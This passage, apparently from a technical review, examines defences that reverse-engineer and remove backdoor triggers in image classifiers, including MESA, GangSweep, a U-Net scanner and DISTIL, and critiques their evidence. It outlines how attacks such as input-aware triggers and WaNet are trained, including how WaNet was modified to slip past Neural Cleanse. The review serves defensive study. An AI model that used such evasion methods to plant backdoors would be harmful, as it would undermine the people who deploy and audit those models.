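### Unlearning with sampled triggers

MESA identifies the target class by checking how successful the triggers for each class are. The defender then retrains the model on images with a trigger and their correct labels, as in Neural Cleanse. Unlike in Neural Cleanse, the defender samples new triggers from the generator in each training step and pastes them onto about 1% of the images. The rest stay clean, which preserves the model's ordinary accuracy.

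In their main experiment, Qiao and colleagues aimed to cover all 3 × 3 triggers as well as they could. There are 2⁹ = 512 black-and-white patterns, or 51 if patterns that can be rotated, flipped or inverted into one another count as the same. They tested all 51. For each one, they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 with 95.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, pasting the trigger at a random position in 1% of the training images. The planted triggers worked between 92.3% and 99.8% of the time.

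After repair with a generator trained at β = 0.9, the planted trigger worked 3.4% of the time on average. Retraining with the planted trigger itself, which a real defender wouldn't have, lowered the average to 2.4%. A comparison method repaired each model ten times, each time using a single trigger found by gradient descent. On some patterns it did about as well as MESA, but on others its results varied widely between runs. In its worst case, the planted trigger still worked over 51% of the time, compared with 5.9% in the worst case for MESA at β = 0.9. Accuracy on clean images did not fall.

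Qiao and colleagues chose β = 0.9 by comparing how well the planted trigger still worked after repair at each threshold, which requires knowing that trigger. A defender who doesn't know it would have to pick a threshold blindly or mix the sub-generators. This makes little difference here, since all three thresholds and the mixture left every planted trigger working less than 9.1% of the time. Results were similar on CIFAR-100 and for ten triggers with random colours, which worked about 2% of the time on average after repair.

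It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the generator. For the mixture, Qiao and colleagues drew only ten triggers, four from one sub-generator and three from each of the other two. The single-trigger searches also produced ten triggers per model, but each repair used only one of them, and no repair using all ten is reported. Since searches from different starting points land in different parts of the region, combining their triggers might have produced much of the same improvement. The worst cases aren't quite comparable either, because the single-trigger method had ten attempts per model, and so more chances to do badly than the mixture, which had one. The experiment is good evidence that several triggers are better than one, but weaker evidence that a defender needs a trained generator to get them.

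A low success rate for the planted trigger also doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) retrained backdoored models on images with the planted trigger and correct labels, the ideal repair in the MESA experiment. In most cases the planted trigger's success rate dropped to roughly chance level, yet they could often still send images to the target class with other changes. Unlike MESA's patches, these changes were computed separately for each image and could shift every pixel by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels. Attacks that strong usually succeed against clean classifiers too, so the result may reflect an ordinary weakness rather than a surviving backdoor, even though Abad and colleagues steer their attack along the direction in which the planted trigger moves the network's internal features. A better test for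 MESA would be to train new generators on the repaired models and see whether any patches still work, but Qiao and colleagues don't report doing this.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report on a US government research programme on backdoors, describes removing them completely as an unsolved problem, because some of the vulnerability may survive any repair.

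### Larger triggers and other attacks

Two independent tests went beyond 3 × 3 patches, and MESA did much worse in both. Sun and colleagues ran it on six ImageNet classifiers with a 30 × 30 trigger, which has 2,700 pixel values instead of 27. They used BadNets and two attacks that make the poisoned training images harder to spot. The table gives the attack success rates of the planted trigger, MESA's triggers and the patches that Sun and colleagues made by hand.

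| Attack | Classes | Planted trigger | MESA | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2 | 91.6% | 65.3% | 98.8% |
| BadNets | 5 | 72.6% | 43.6% | 89.2% |
| Hidden trigger | 2 | 94.0% | 54.9% | 99.8% |
| Hidden trigger | 5 | 74.6% | 50.3% | 82.3% |
| Clean label | 2 | 90.0% | 35.9% | 93.8% |
| Clean label | 5 | 59.0% | 40.1% | 67.9% |

MESA includes weaker triggers on purpose, so its average should be lower than that of the best patches. But in three of the six cases it fell below 50%, the lowest threshold that Qiao and colleagues used. The comparison measures how strong the triggers are, not how well they would repair the model. Still, triggers that rarely activate a backdoor seem unlikely to help much in unlearning it.

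*NNoculation* (2020), which proposes a competing repair method, tested MESA on eight backdoored models with a wider range of attacks. MESA did not find the target class of any of them, though the comparison lists five as outside MESA's scope. The testers then supplied the target class. On a face-recognition model with sunglasses as the trigger, the repair cut the attack success rate from 99.98% to 1.88%, but ordinary accuracy also fell from 97.89% to 77.64%. On a traffic-sign model whose trigger was a photo filter, it cut the success rate from 90.06% to 5.58%, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

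The experiments behind these results matched MESA's assumptions. The defender has to know the trigger's approximate size, which *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) calls a "strong assumption". In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the defender had the exact size, and the generator's triggers overwrote a square at a random position, as the attacker's did. The defender also needs white-box access. The experiments used 8,000 clean, labelled images to train the generators and repair the model, and another 2,000 to measure the result.

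Qiao and colleagues suggest relaxing the size assumption by using a convolutional generator, which is better suited to large images, and having it also output a transparency value for each pixel. The generator could then produce triggers of any shape up to a maximum size, though still not sample-specific ones.

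## Generators that make a different trigger for each image

MESA's triggers differ from one another, but any one of them should work on every image. Modeling sample-specific triggers requires a generator conditioned on the image. GangSweep's generator adds a mask to each image. In *Detecting and Mitigating Backdoor Attacks with Dynamic and Invisible Triggers*, Zheng, Hua and Zhang (2023) train a network that redraws the whole image.

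### Attacks with varying triggers

Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, train the classifier together with a small network *g* that takes an image and outputs a trigger for it. Without further pressure, *g* settles on one trigger for all images, so they add a diversity loss:

L_div = ‖*x* − *x′*‖ / ‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x′*)‖

Here *x* and *x′* are two different training images. If they differ by 10, the loss is 20 when their triggers differ by 0.5 and 2 when their triggers differ by 5.

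Even if triggers look different, one made for a particular image could still work on others. To prevent this, about 10% of the training examples carry a trigger made for another image and keep their correct label. Another 10% carry their own trigger and the target label. After training, an image's own trigger produced the target label for more than 99% of test images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. With a trigger made for a different image, the classifiers still gave the correct answer for 95.3% of images on MNIST, 88.2% on CIFAR-10 and 96.8% on GTSRB.

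*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), a later attack by the same two researchers, bends the image slightly without adding anything to it. The attacker draws random shifts for a 4 × 4 grid of points, interpolates them smoothly over the whole image, and applies the same warp to every image. The warp is hard to see, and forty people who tried to tell altered traffic signs from originals were wrong 28% of the time, compared with at most 7.7% for four older attacks.

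WaNet applies the same warp to every image, but the resulting changes in pixel values depend on the image, because a warp moves existing pixels. It shifts the edge of a sign but leaves a plain patch of sky unchanged.

In a third approach, Salem, Wen and colleagues' *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2022) uses a backdoor generating network to turn random noise into a square trigger, which the attacker pastes at one of several locations. A conditional version also takes the target class as an input. Like the generator DeepInspect uses for defense, the network works from noise, so its triggers don't depend on the image. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), a paper on detecting backdoors, excludes the attack from its tests of sample-specific triggers for this reason. On handwritten digits, the network's triggers looked very similar until Salem and colleagues added another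 dropout layer, which randomly switches off some of the outputs.

### Why a fixed pattern fits them badly

A single Neural Cleanse mask and pattern cannot reproduce WaNet's warp on every image, because the Neural Cleanse formula computes a pixel's new value only from its old value and the mask and pattern at that position, while the warp also uses neighbouring pixels. Suppose that at some spot the warp replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its right-hand neighbour. With 0 for black and 1 for white, an edge 0, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, 0.5, 1, 1 if the next pixel is also white, while 0, 0, 0, 0 in a plain black area stays the same. The second pixel starts at 0 in both rows but has to become 0.5 in the first and stay at 0 in the second.

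At first, a fixed pattern could still activate the backdoor without imitating the warp, because the classifiers that Nguyen and Tran trained on a single warp learned small pixel-level artefacts instead. Neural Cleanse detected these classifiers by finding a few scattered points that worked as a trigger. Nguyen and Tran then applied randomly disturbed versions of the warp to 20% of the training images and kept the correct labels. After that, the pattern that Neural Cleanse found for the target class looked much like the one it found for a clean model.

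Input-aware triggers are harder to capture with a fixed pattern than those from the backdoor generating network, because their training penalizes any trigger that carries over from one image to another. A single mask and pattern can describe any one trigger that the backdoor generating network produces, and a noise-driven generator could in principle describe them all. Neural Cleanse judged all the models backdoored with this network clean, but that might be only because Salem and colleagues had also made every class a target, so its outlier test had no clean classes for comparison.

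### How GangSweep trains its generator

Zhu and colleagues assume that the defender has the model and a small set of clean, labelled images. They train a separate generator for each class *t*, repeating these steps:

1. Feed a clean image *x* to the generator *G*, a ResNet of a type that other researchers had used to turn one kind of picture into another.
2. Scale the output to values between 0 and 1 and add it to *x*.
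3. Run the frozen classifier on *x* + *G*(*x*).
4. Compute the loss and adjust the weights of *G*.

They call the arrangement a GAN, although, as in DeepInspect, the classifier that stands in for the discriminator never learns.

The loss has two parts. The margin loss compares the target class with its strongest rival:

L_adv = max(highest probability of any other class − probability of *t*, *k*)

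Zhu and colleagues set *k* to 0. Suppose *x* shows a 2 and the target is 8. If the classifier gives 70% to 2 and 20% to 8, the margin loss is 0.5. Once 8 leads, even by 41% to 40%, the loss is 0 and only the size of the mask matters. DeepInspect's logarithmic loss would keep falling as the probability of 8 rose.

The size penalty, L_pert, is the average L2 norm of *G*(*x*), which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The total is

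L = L_pert + α · L_adv

where α starts at 2. After the first iteration it switches to ½ whenever L_pert is larger than L_adv and back to 2 whenever it is smaller. With L_pert at 0.3 and L_adv at 0.5, α is 2 and the margin loss contributes 1.0 to the total. If L_adv falls to 0.2, α drops to ½ and the contribution shrinks to 0.1, so training concentrates on making the mask smaller. Unlike the adjustable weight in Neural Cleanse, the switch takes no account of the attack success rate.

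Whether the switch works depends on the units of the two loss terms, which Zhu and colleagues don't specify. A difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, while a 4 × 4 square that turns sixteen black pixels white has an L2 norm of 4. On those scales, drawing the full square would add 4 to the loss and drawing nothing would add at most 2, so the generator would get a lower loss by leaving the image unchanged. Presumably the implementation averages the norm over pixels or uses the classifier's raw scores instead of probabilities.

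### Why the masks look alike for a backdoored class

In the digit experiment, GangSweep's masks barely depended on the image for the backdoored class but clearly did for a clean one. One explanation is that the generator uses the same weights for every image. If the class has a backdoor, the generator can lower the loss on all images by learning to draw the trigger in its corner, largely regardless of what the image shows. A clean class has no planted trigger to learn, so the masks vary with the image. For example, the smallest change that turns a 2 into a 0 adds and covers different strokes from the one that turns a 6 into a 0.

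Zhu and colleagues give a more geometric explanation. Natural images fill only a thin region, or manifold, of the space of all possible pixel combinations, and backdoor training places images with the trigger inside that region. Their generator first compresses the image, much as an auto-encoder does. They argue that this compression keeps the generator's masks close to the manifold and therefore close to the trigger, whereas ordinary attacks on single images leave the manifold.

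They support this with a CIFAR-10 classifier that has a 3 × 3 white square as its trigger and "deer" as its target class. For two pictures of cars, three standard attacks returned scattered pixel changes with nothing in common, while GangSweep returned two similar masks that resembled the square. But the three attacks had an L2 limit of 0.1. A white square that raises 27 values by 0.5 each has a norm of about 2.6, so the attacks could not have returned the trigger. They also worked on each image separately, so nothing in the procedure favored a change that works on both. The experiment shows that GangSweep's masks can be consistent, but it doesn't show that the manifold is the reason.

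### Two triggers and a trigger that moves

Zhu and colleagues also compared GangSweep with Neural Cleanse on models with more than one trigger position. In one model, the attacker used squares in both bottom corners at the same time. GangSweep's mask contained both squares, but Neural Cleanse found only the one on the right. In another, the attacker stamped a single square in the left or right corner, chosen at random for each image. GangSweep's mask again covered both positions, while Neural Cleanse returned a mask away from both.

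Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the loss. They argue that once Neural Cleanse finds a pattern that works, its loss is close to zero and the gradient no longer pushes the pattern towards the remaining triggers.

The size penalty may be just as important. One full-strength square covering sixteen pixels has an L1 norm of 16 and an L2 norm of 4. Two half-strength squares of that size have the same L1 norm but an L2 norm of about 2.8. If the two faint squares activate the backdoor as well as the bright one does, they incur a lower L2 penalty in GangSweep but the same L1 penalty in Neural Cleanse. A single-pattern search with an L2 penalty would show how much of the improvement comes from the generator, but Zhu and colleagues don't report one.

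Neither model had a sample-specific trigger. A fixed mask with a square in each corner would describe the triggers in both, so these cases show that GangSweep can find several static triggers but give little evidence about triggers that depend on the image.

### A network that redraws the whole image

Zheng and colleagues replace the added mask with a full transformation, *x′* = *G*(*x*). Their generator is a U-Net, which compresses an image and rebuilds it, with extra connections that carry fine detail from the early layers directly to the late ones. A U-Net can easily copy an image and needs little training data. It can also both brighten and darken pixels, which a warp requires. If GangSweep's masks do lie between 0 and 1 when it adds them, they can only brighten pixels.

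The loss for class *t* is

L = λ₁ · cross-entropy(*t*, *f*(*G*(*x*))) + λ₂ · MSE(*x*, *G*(*x*)) + λ₃ · LPIPS(*x*, *G*(*x*))

with weights of 0.1, 1 and 0.1 in the experiments. The cross-entropy rewards images that the classifier *f* assigns to class *t*. The other two terms keep the new image close to the old one. MSE, the mean squared error, compares them pixel by pixel. LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, runs both images through another trained network and compares the features it extracts.

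The loss includes LPIPS because MSE can penalise a change in brightness and a change in colour equally. Adding 0.1 to the red, green and blue values of a pixel gives a total squared error of 0.03. Adding 0.17 to red alone gives about the same error, but the pixel turns visibly redder. When Zheng and colleagues left LPIPS out, training sometimes ended with images with the right texture but badly wrong colours.

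The scanner first trains the U-Net for 20 epochs to reproduce its input, without reference to any class. It then trains a separate copy of this network for each class with the full loss. Every generator therefore starts by changing almost nothing and learns how much it must change an image for the classifier to assign it to that class. The scanner compares the average size of this change across classes and flags any class for which it is abnormally small.

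GangSweep also treats a class as suspect only if masks made for some images succeed more than 90% of the time on other images from the same source class. This persistence test makes sense for a static trigger, but the input-aware attack trains classifiers to ignore triggers made for other images. Its CIFAR-10 model misclassified only 11.8% of images carrying such a trigger. A generator that reproduced the attacker's triggers perfectly would therefore fail the test, though a generator might pass by finding some other pattern that works across images. Zheng and colleagues drop the requirement and never apply a change made for one image to another.

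### Results on WaNet

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on seven classifiers backdoored with WaNet and seven clean counterparts. The defender had 1% of the clean training data, which is 600 digits, 500 CIFAR-10 images or about 390 traffic signs (roughly nine per class). They scanned each model ten times with different random seeds. The table gives the average anomaly index, and both methods use a cutoff of 2. The last column counts the scans of the backdoored model in which the U-Net method flagged both the target class and at least one clean class.

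| Dataset | Classifier | Neural Cleanse, clean | Neural Cleanse, WaNet | U-Net, clean | U-Net, WaNet | Extra classes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small network | 1.10 | 0.75 | 1.07 | 5.41 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | PreActRes18 | 2.52 | 2.32 | 1.66 | 5.06 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 1.91 | 4.00 | 1.94 | 4.01 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 1.30 | 1.59 | 1.30 | 2.98 | 1 of 10 |
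| GTSRB | PreActRes18 | 2.65 | 1.52 | 1.99 | 4.92 | 1 of 10 |
| GTSRB | VGG16 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.89 | 6.36 | 4 of 10 |
| GTSRB | MobileNetV2 | 2.42 | 3.98 | 1.95 | 3.24 | 4 of 10 |

In the 70 scans of backdoored models, the U-Net method found the target class 68 times, and in 13 of those scans it also flagged a clean class. Neural Cleanse found the target 17 times, also flagging a clean class in 15 of those scans, and in another 14 it reported a backdoor but named only wrong classes. Most of the U-Net method's flags on clean classes were on traffic signs. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these may result from the larger number of classes and from the attack's side effects on classes other than the target.

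The results for the clean models are less reassuring than they look, because four of the seven averages lie between 1.89 and 1.99, just under the cutoff of 2. An average of 1.99 over ten scans very probably means that some of those scans scored above 2 and would have wrongly flagged a clean model as backdoored. Zheng and colleagues break down the individual scans for the backdoored models but not for the clean ones.

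The experiments cover only one attack, WaNet. Since WaNet applies the same warp to every image, a U-Net can imitate it by learning one rule. Input-aware triggers, which come from a separately trained network, may be harder to imitate.

To repair the classifier, they alter some clean images with the flagged class's generator, label them correctly, and fine-tune the classifier for ten epochs on these and the unaltered images. The table compares the attack success rate after this repair with the rate after fine-tuning on clean images alone.

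| Dataset | Fine-tuning images | 1% of clean data | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clean only | 99.77% | 99.55% | 98.49% |
| MNIST | With generated images | 0.07% | 0.08% | 0.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean only | 97.66% | 83.28% | 82.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | With generated images | 19.20% | 9.45% | 2.58% |
| GTSRB | Clean only | 93.60% | 94.63% | 94.65% |
| GTSRB | With generated images | 0.79% | 0.43% | 0.19% |

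Ordinary accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on MNIST and GTSRB and by 1.18 points on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data. Fine-tuning on clean images alone lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy slightly more, so the generated images don't seem to have caused the drop. However, the comparison used a low learning rate. At higher rates, fine-tuning on clean images removed more of the backdoor but risked a larger loss of accuracy.

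### What flexibility costs

A network that fools the classifier by making a different, minimal change to each image is also a fast adversarial attack, and Xiao and colleagues built one for that purpose. An image-conditioned generator should therefore succeed for clean classes too, so the scanner depends entirely on how large a change each class needs.

Let *S*(*t*) be the size of the smallest fixed change that sends nearly all images to class *t*, and let *s*(*t*) be the smallest average size when each image may have its own change. A generator is free to make the same change everywhere, so

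*s*(*t*) ≤ *S*(*t*) for every class *t*.

Letting the trigger vary by image reduces the size of the change needed for every class, but probably not by the same amount. If the attacker planted a small static trigger, a small fixed change already works for the target class, so varying it helps little. The reduction may be much larger for clean classes, because a change that only has to work on one image can use whatever that image contains. Suppose a fixed change has to measure 16 for the target class and 100 for a typical clean class, and per-image changes reduce these to 12 and 20. The target class then needs a change 60% as large as a clean class does, instead of 16%, and is much harder to pick out. With a sample-specific trigger, however, *S*(*t*) may be no smaller for the target class than for the others, so the defender has little choice but to use per-image changes and accept this risk.

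Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) measured something close to this trade-off in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*. Their method, FeatureRE, learns a transformation of the input, as do *UNICORN* and BTI-DBF. They scanned 20 clean CIFAR-10 classifiers and 20 with input-aware backdoors, varying how far the U-Net could change an image. At the tightest limit, 0.05, FeatureRE missed two backdoored models and flagged no clean ones. At 0.15 it missed one backdoored model and flagged one clean one, and at 0.35 it caught every backdoored model but flagged three clean ones. These differences are only two or three models, but they go in the expected direction.

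A flexible search can find many natural weaknesses in clean models. Tao and colleagues found their 315 by searching over several kinds of transformation, while existing scanners found at most 65 in the same models. In a clean network, their image-dependent patches that turned cats into birds were as large as the planted patches they used for comparison, so size would not have distinguished the two. They also searched for small changes to an image's frequency spectrum, which none of the attacks they had collected used as a trigger. On average, such changes caused 20 clean models to assign 89.4% of images to a chosen class.

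Even so, the U-Net method separated WaNet models from clean ones on average. This may be partly because a single generator trained on a few hundred images can't find the best change for each one and has to rely on rules that work for many. A planted backdoor provides such a rule. If this explanation is right, a larger generator or more training could make detection worse, but Zheng and colleagues don't test this.

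The content of a change might also help detect a backdoor when its size does not. In the digit experiment in *Universal Soldier*, the search had no limit on mask size and moved towards the trigger only for the backdoored class. However, the trigger was a fixed pattern and the task was very simple.

### Backdoors with no trigger to generate

A sample-targeted backdoor makes the classifier mislabel one or a few images that the attacker chose in advance. Unlike a sample-specific trigger, it works without altering the image at test time. The simplest version adds one photograph of a car to the training data with the label "cat". Subtler versions keep all labels correct but slightly alter some cat pictures in the training data, so that the network's internal features for them resemble those of the chosen car. After training, the classifier labels that car photograph "cat" but classifies other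 cars normally.

*CLEAR* (2021), by Zhu, Ning and colleagues, shares four of GangSweep's five authors. It tested GangSweep and Neural Cleanse on models with sample-targeted backdoors, and neither method detected any of them on CIFAR-10, a set of car photographs or a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The masks they produced looked like the universal adversarial perturbations that can also be found for clean models. A better generator wouldn't help, because the attack creates no shortcut from other images to the target class. The U-Net method should fail for the same reason, although nobody appears to have tested it.

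Zhu, Ning and colleagues propose a scanner that searches the network's feature space instead of generating images. They expect the attack to leave a small pocket of the target class there, surrounded by the original class. Each search starts from the features of five correctly classified images and adjusts them until their average falls into another class while all five stay in the original one. If more than half of the searches succeed, they report a backdoor. This caught between 87% and 100% of the backdoored models on CIFAR-10 and the car photographs, and between 60% and 95% on the ImageNet subset, but they don't report how often it flags clean models.

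## Steering a pretrained diffusion model towards triggers

Every generator described so far learns from the suspect classifier, so the defender has to train a new generator for each classifier. DISTIL, the method of Mirzaei and colleagues, avoids this by steering an existing diffusion model with the suspect classifier's gradients.

### Guiding a diffusion model with a classifier

To train a diffusion model, developers repeatedly add a little random noise to photographs until nothing recognizable remains, and train a network to predict the noise they added. If each step shrinks the pixel values by 0.5% and adds fresh noise, less than 1% of the original photograph is left after 1,000 steps. To produce a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and works backwards. At step *t*, it takes the noisy image *x*ₜ and outputs a mean μ(*x*ₜ) and variance Σ(*x*ₜ) for a slightly cleaner image. The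 sampler draws *x*ₜ₋₁ from the normal distribution with that mean and variance, and the last step gives the finished picture *x*₀.

Without further guidance, the result could show anything the model has learned to draw. Classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021, pushes it towards a chosen class *y*. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, a paper on OpenAI's text-to-image system of that name, give the shifted mean as

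μ̂ = μ(*x*ₜ) + *s* · Σ(*x*ₜ) · ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*ₜ)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and *s* is its weight. A larger *s* gives better pictures but less variety.

### One run of DISTIL

Suppose the carmaker's engineers want to know whether some trigger turns stop signs into speed limit signs. Stop signs are then the source class and speed limit signs the target class. At each denoising step, Mirzaei and colleagues use the mean

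μ̃ = μ(*x*ₜ) + Σ(*x*ₜ) · ∇ log [*f*(target | *x*ₜ) / *f*(source | *x*ₜ)] + λ₁ · ηₜ

where *f* is the suspect classifier, ηₜ is an array of random numbers between 0 and 1, and λ₁ sets their strength. The logarithm of the ratio equals the classifier's raw score for the target class minus its raw score for the source class, so the gradient raises one and lowers the other.

Suppose that, for a single pixel, the diffusion model predicts a mean of 0.40 with a variance of 0.01, and the gradient is 5. Guidance then adds 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 to the mean. If λ₁ is 0.3 and the random number is 0.5, the noise term adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the sampler draws the new pixel value from a distribution centered around 0.60.

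For one pair of classes, the procedure is:

1. Draw an image of pure noise.
2. Run 50 denoising steps with the shifted mean.
3. Give the finished image to the suspect classifier on its own, and accept it as a candidate trigger if the target class gets a probability of at least 0.95.
4. Otherwise start again from new noise, up to a maximum of five rounds.

DISTIL does this for every ordered pair of classes and then measures how well each accepted trigger works on other images of the source class.

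The acceptance test is needed because the ratio ignores every other class. An image with 1% probability for the target and 0.01% for the source has the same ratio as one with 99% and 0.99%, but the classifier assigns the first image to a third class. Mirzaei and colleagues give 0.95 as an example threshold in the main paper, while the pseudocode in their supplement uses 0.9 and doesn't limit the number of attempts. A lower threshold leads to fewer restarts but accepts weaker candidates.

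Neither threshold separates a trigger from an ordinary picture of the target class. Classifier guidance was designed to generate such pictures, and a convincing speed limit sign would pass with a probability near 1. Only the later test on source images could reject it. If the engineers have clean photographs of stop signs, they can use a variant called hybrid conditioning, which combines *x*ₜ with those photographs before computing the gradient. The search then favours patterns that work on top of a stop sign, which is much closer to what a trigger has to do.

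### What "latent" means here

The "L" in DISTIL stands for "latent", and Mirzaei and colleagues say their method searches the diffusion model's latent space rather than pixel space. In many image generators, "latent" would refer to a compressed code like the one in DeepInspect's auto-encoder.

DISTIL's default diffusion model is a lightweight version of GLIDE, which has no such code. GLIDE's main network denoises 64 × 64 images directly, and Nichol and colleagues use "latent variables" to mean the noisy images. DISTIL's formula fits this reading, since it feeds *x*ₜ straight into the classifier. So the search still runs over pixels. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 values, four times as many as one of the traffic-sign images. If the search is narrower than an ordinary pixel search, that is because each denoising step pulls the image towards the kind of picture the diffusion model was trained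 on.

### Two arguments against adversarial noise

A search that can change pixels freely may end in faint adversarial noise, which works on clean classifiers too. Mirzaei and colleagues argue that this is much less likely with DISTIL because it searches with a generator of realistic images. They also argue that the random term ηₜ should favour triggers because it disturbs the search. Adversarial noise tends to stop working after a small disturbance, whereas a planted trigger should survive one.

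They tested both ideas on TrojAI, a benchmark from the US research programme that Reese and colleagues describe. Its rounds get harder, from five classes of synthetic traffic signs in Round 0 to up to 130 classes and up to four triggers per model in Round 11. The triggers are mostly coloured polygons and photo filters. The table gives the percentage of models each version judged correctly, with averages over the six rounds added.

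| Version | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DISTIL | 83.1 | 82.9 | 79.5 | 78.4 | 84.6 | 80.4 | 81.5 |
| No added noise | 81.9 | 80.5 | 76.3 | 74.4 | 81.6 | 76.9 | 78.6 |
| Fixed settings instead of tuned ones | 80.6 | 76.4 | 72.8 | 74.1 | 78.0 | 73.3 | 75.9 |
| Fast DISTIL | 78.0 | 79.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 | 82.3 | 75.6 | 77.5 |
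| Diffusion model trained on ImageNet | 81.9 | 80.3 | 78.4 | 78.2 | 81.0 | 78.4 | 79.7 |
| Diffusion model trained on LSUN | 78.6 | 74.2 | 73.8 | 75.1 | 80.3 | 77.0 | 76.5 |
| DISTIL with clean images | 84.5 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 81.8 | 86.0 | 83.9 | 83.7 |
| Pixel search with clean images, no diffusion model | 74.5 | 73.0 | 65.2 | 64.9 | 60.5 | 57.4 | 65.9 |

The main paper calls these figures accuracy, but the supplement labels the same figures for standard DISTIL as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The two measures can differ a lot. The rows are still comparable if they all use the same measure.

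### Does the natural-image model explain the gain?

The last two rows are the fairest test of the diffusion model because both versions had clean images. Removing the diffusion model lowers performance by 10 points in Round 0 and 26.5 in Round 11. No other change in the table makes nearly as much difference, so the diffusion model helps on this benchmark.

It is less clear that the diffusion model helps by keeping the search among natural images. The supplement shows patterns that DISTIL produced from clean models and describes them as noisy and lacking coherent structure. Mirzaei and colleagues take this as a good sign that DISTIL doesn't find triggers where there are none. But a generator confined to realistic pictures shouldn't produce noise. The guidance, the added noise or both must be pushing the samples well away from natural images, at least for clean models.

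Nichol and colleagues saw something similar when they guided a diffusion model with CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a caption. CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score more than an alternative method, but human judges found the alternative's pictures more realistic and closer to the caption. Nichol and colleagues suspect that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples for CLIP, which would mean that using a diffusion model isn't enough to prevent them.

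That happened even though they had trained their CLIP models on noisy images. Ordinary classifiers have no such training, and Nichol and colleagues expect them to give worse guidance because the half-finished images are unlike their training data. A traffic-sign classifier that receives a nearly pure noise image will still output 43 probabilities, but their gradient may have little to do with stop signs. The formula also multiplies the gradient by the variance Σ, which is typically largest in the early, noisiest steps. Mirzaei and colleagues write that guided diffusion models have already learned to follow gradients, but in the method that Nichol and colleagues describe, the diffusion model is trained without a classifier's gradient, and the classifier is the model that has to be adapted.

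The choice of diffusion model matters somewhat. Replacing GLIDE with a model trained on ImageNet lowers DISTIL's score by 1.8 points on average, and replacing it with one trained on LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, lowers it by 5.0. Mirzaei and colleagues call these changes modest, but the drop with the LSUN model is 8.7 points in Round 1. The diffusion model could be a worse match for other tasks. OpenAI removed pictures of people from the training data of the GLIDE model it released, so if DISTIL uses that version, it may be a poor source of triggers for face-recognition models.

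### What the added noise does

Leaving out the noise lowers DISTIL's score by 1.2 to 4.0 points, depending on the round. The standard deviation of its scores over ten runs was 0.2 to 1.3 points, so the drop is larger than chance would explain in most rounds, though not in Round 0.

*Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (Sun and Kolter, 2023) provides better evidence. Its method, SmoothInv, starts from one clean image and searches for a change of limited size that makes the classifier assign it to the target class. During the search, it averages the classifier's predictions over 40 copies of the image with different random noise. Sun and Kolter tested it on four backdoored classifiers with patch triggers, the smallest of which was a single pixel. When applied to clean images, the changes it found had attack success rates between 88.0% and 99.5%. The same search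 without the noise reached only 36.0% to 84.9%.

SmoothInv also gives a reason to be careful with natural images. In one version, a pretrained diffusion model denoised the noisy copies before they were passed to the classifier. This version did worse on all four classifiers. Sun and Kolter then planted a trigger that was itself a patch of random noise. The diffusion model erased it, and its success rate fell to zero. Without the diffusion model, SmoothInv still recovered patterns that worked 64.8% or 91.2% of the time, depending on the size limit. DISTIL uses its diffusion model to generate triggers, not to denoise images, but it could also struggle with triggers that look like noise.

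How far SmoothInv supports DISTIL depends on where DISTIL adds its noise, and DISTIL's paper is inconsistent about this. The main text says the noise enters the classifier's input, as in SmoothInv, but the formula and the supplement's pseudocode add it to the mean of the denoising step. Noise in the classifier's input affects only the gradient, whereas noise in the mean becomes part of the image. The classifier still receives that noise at the next step, but whatever the denoising doesn't remove ends up in the finished trigger. The random numbers all lie between 0 and 1, so they don't cancel out, and with λ₁ at 0.3 they brighten each pixel by an average of 0.15 per step.

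The pseudocode also multiplies the noise by the step number *t*, which counts down from 50. With λ₁ at 0.3, the first step as written would add as much as 15 to each pixel, while the image's starting noise has a standard deviation of 1. Either λ₁ is far smaller in practice or *t* has been rescaled.

The strength of the noise probably matters a lot. In the row with fixed settings, Mirzaei and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.3 and the acceptance threshold to 0.95 without tuning. This version did worse in every round than the one with no noise, so badly chosen noise may be worse than none, though the threshold could also explain the difference. They see the result as evidence that the method is robust to poor settings. But the tuned values come from TrojAI's training models, whose labels identify the backdoored ones. A carmaker with one suspicious model has no such models to tune on, so the results with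 fixed settings may be a better guide to what it can expect.

### A distribution that nobody trained

If the guidance worked perfectly, and leaving aside the added noise, DISTIL would draw images with a probability proportional to

*p*(*x*) · *f*(target | *x*) / *f*(source | *x*)

where *p*(*x*) is the diffusion model's own distribution over pictures. An image that is half as likely as another under *p* but has ten times its ratio would come up five times as often. The acceptance test then discards every image whose target probability is too low. In practice the guidance is only approximate, since the classifier's gradients on noisy images are unreliable.

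DISTIL favors candidates that are likely under the diffusion model, whether or not attackers prefer such triggers, whereas MESA's sub-generators should sample all patches above a success threshold equally often. DISTIL also has no size penalty, so a candidate is a whole image rather than a small patch.

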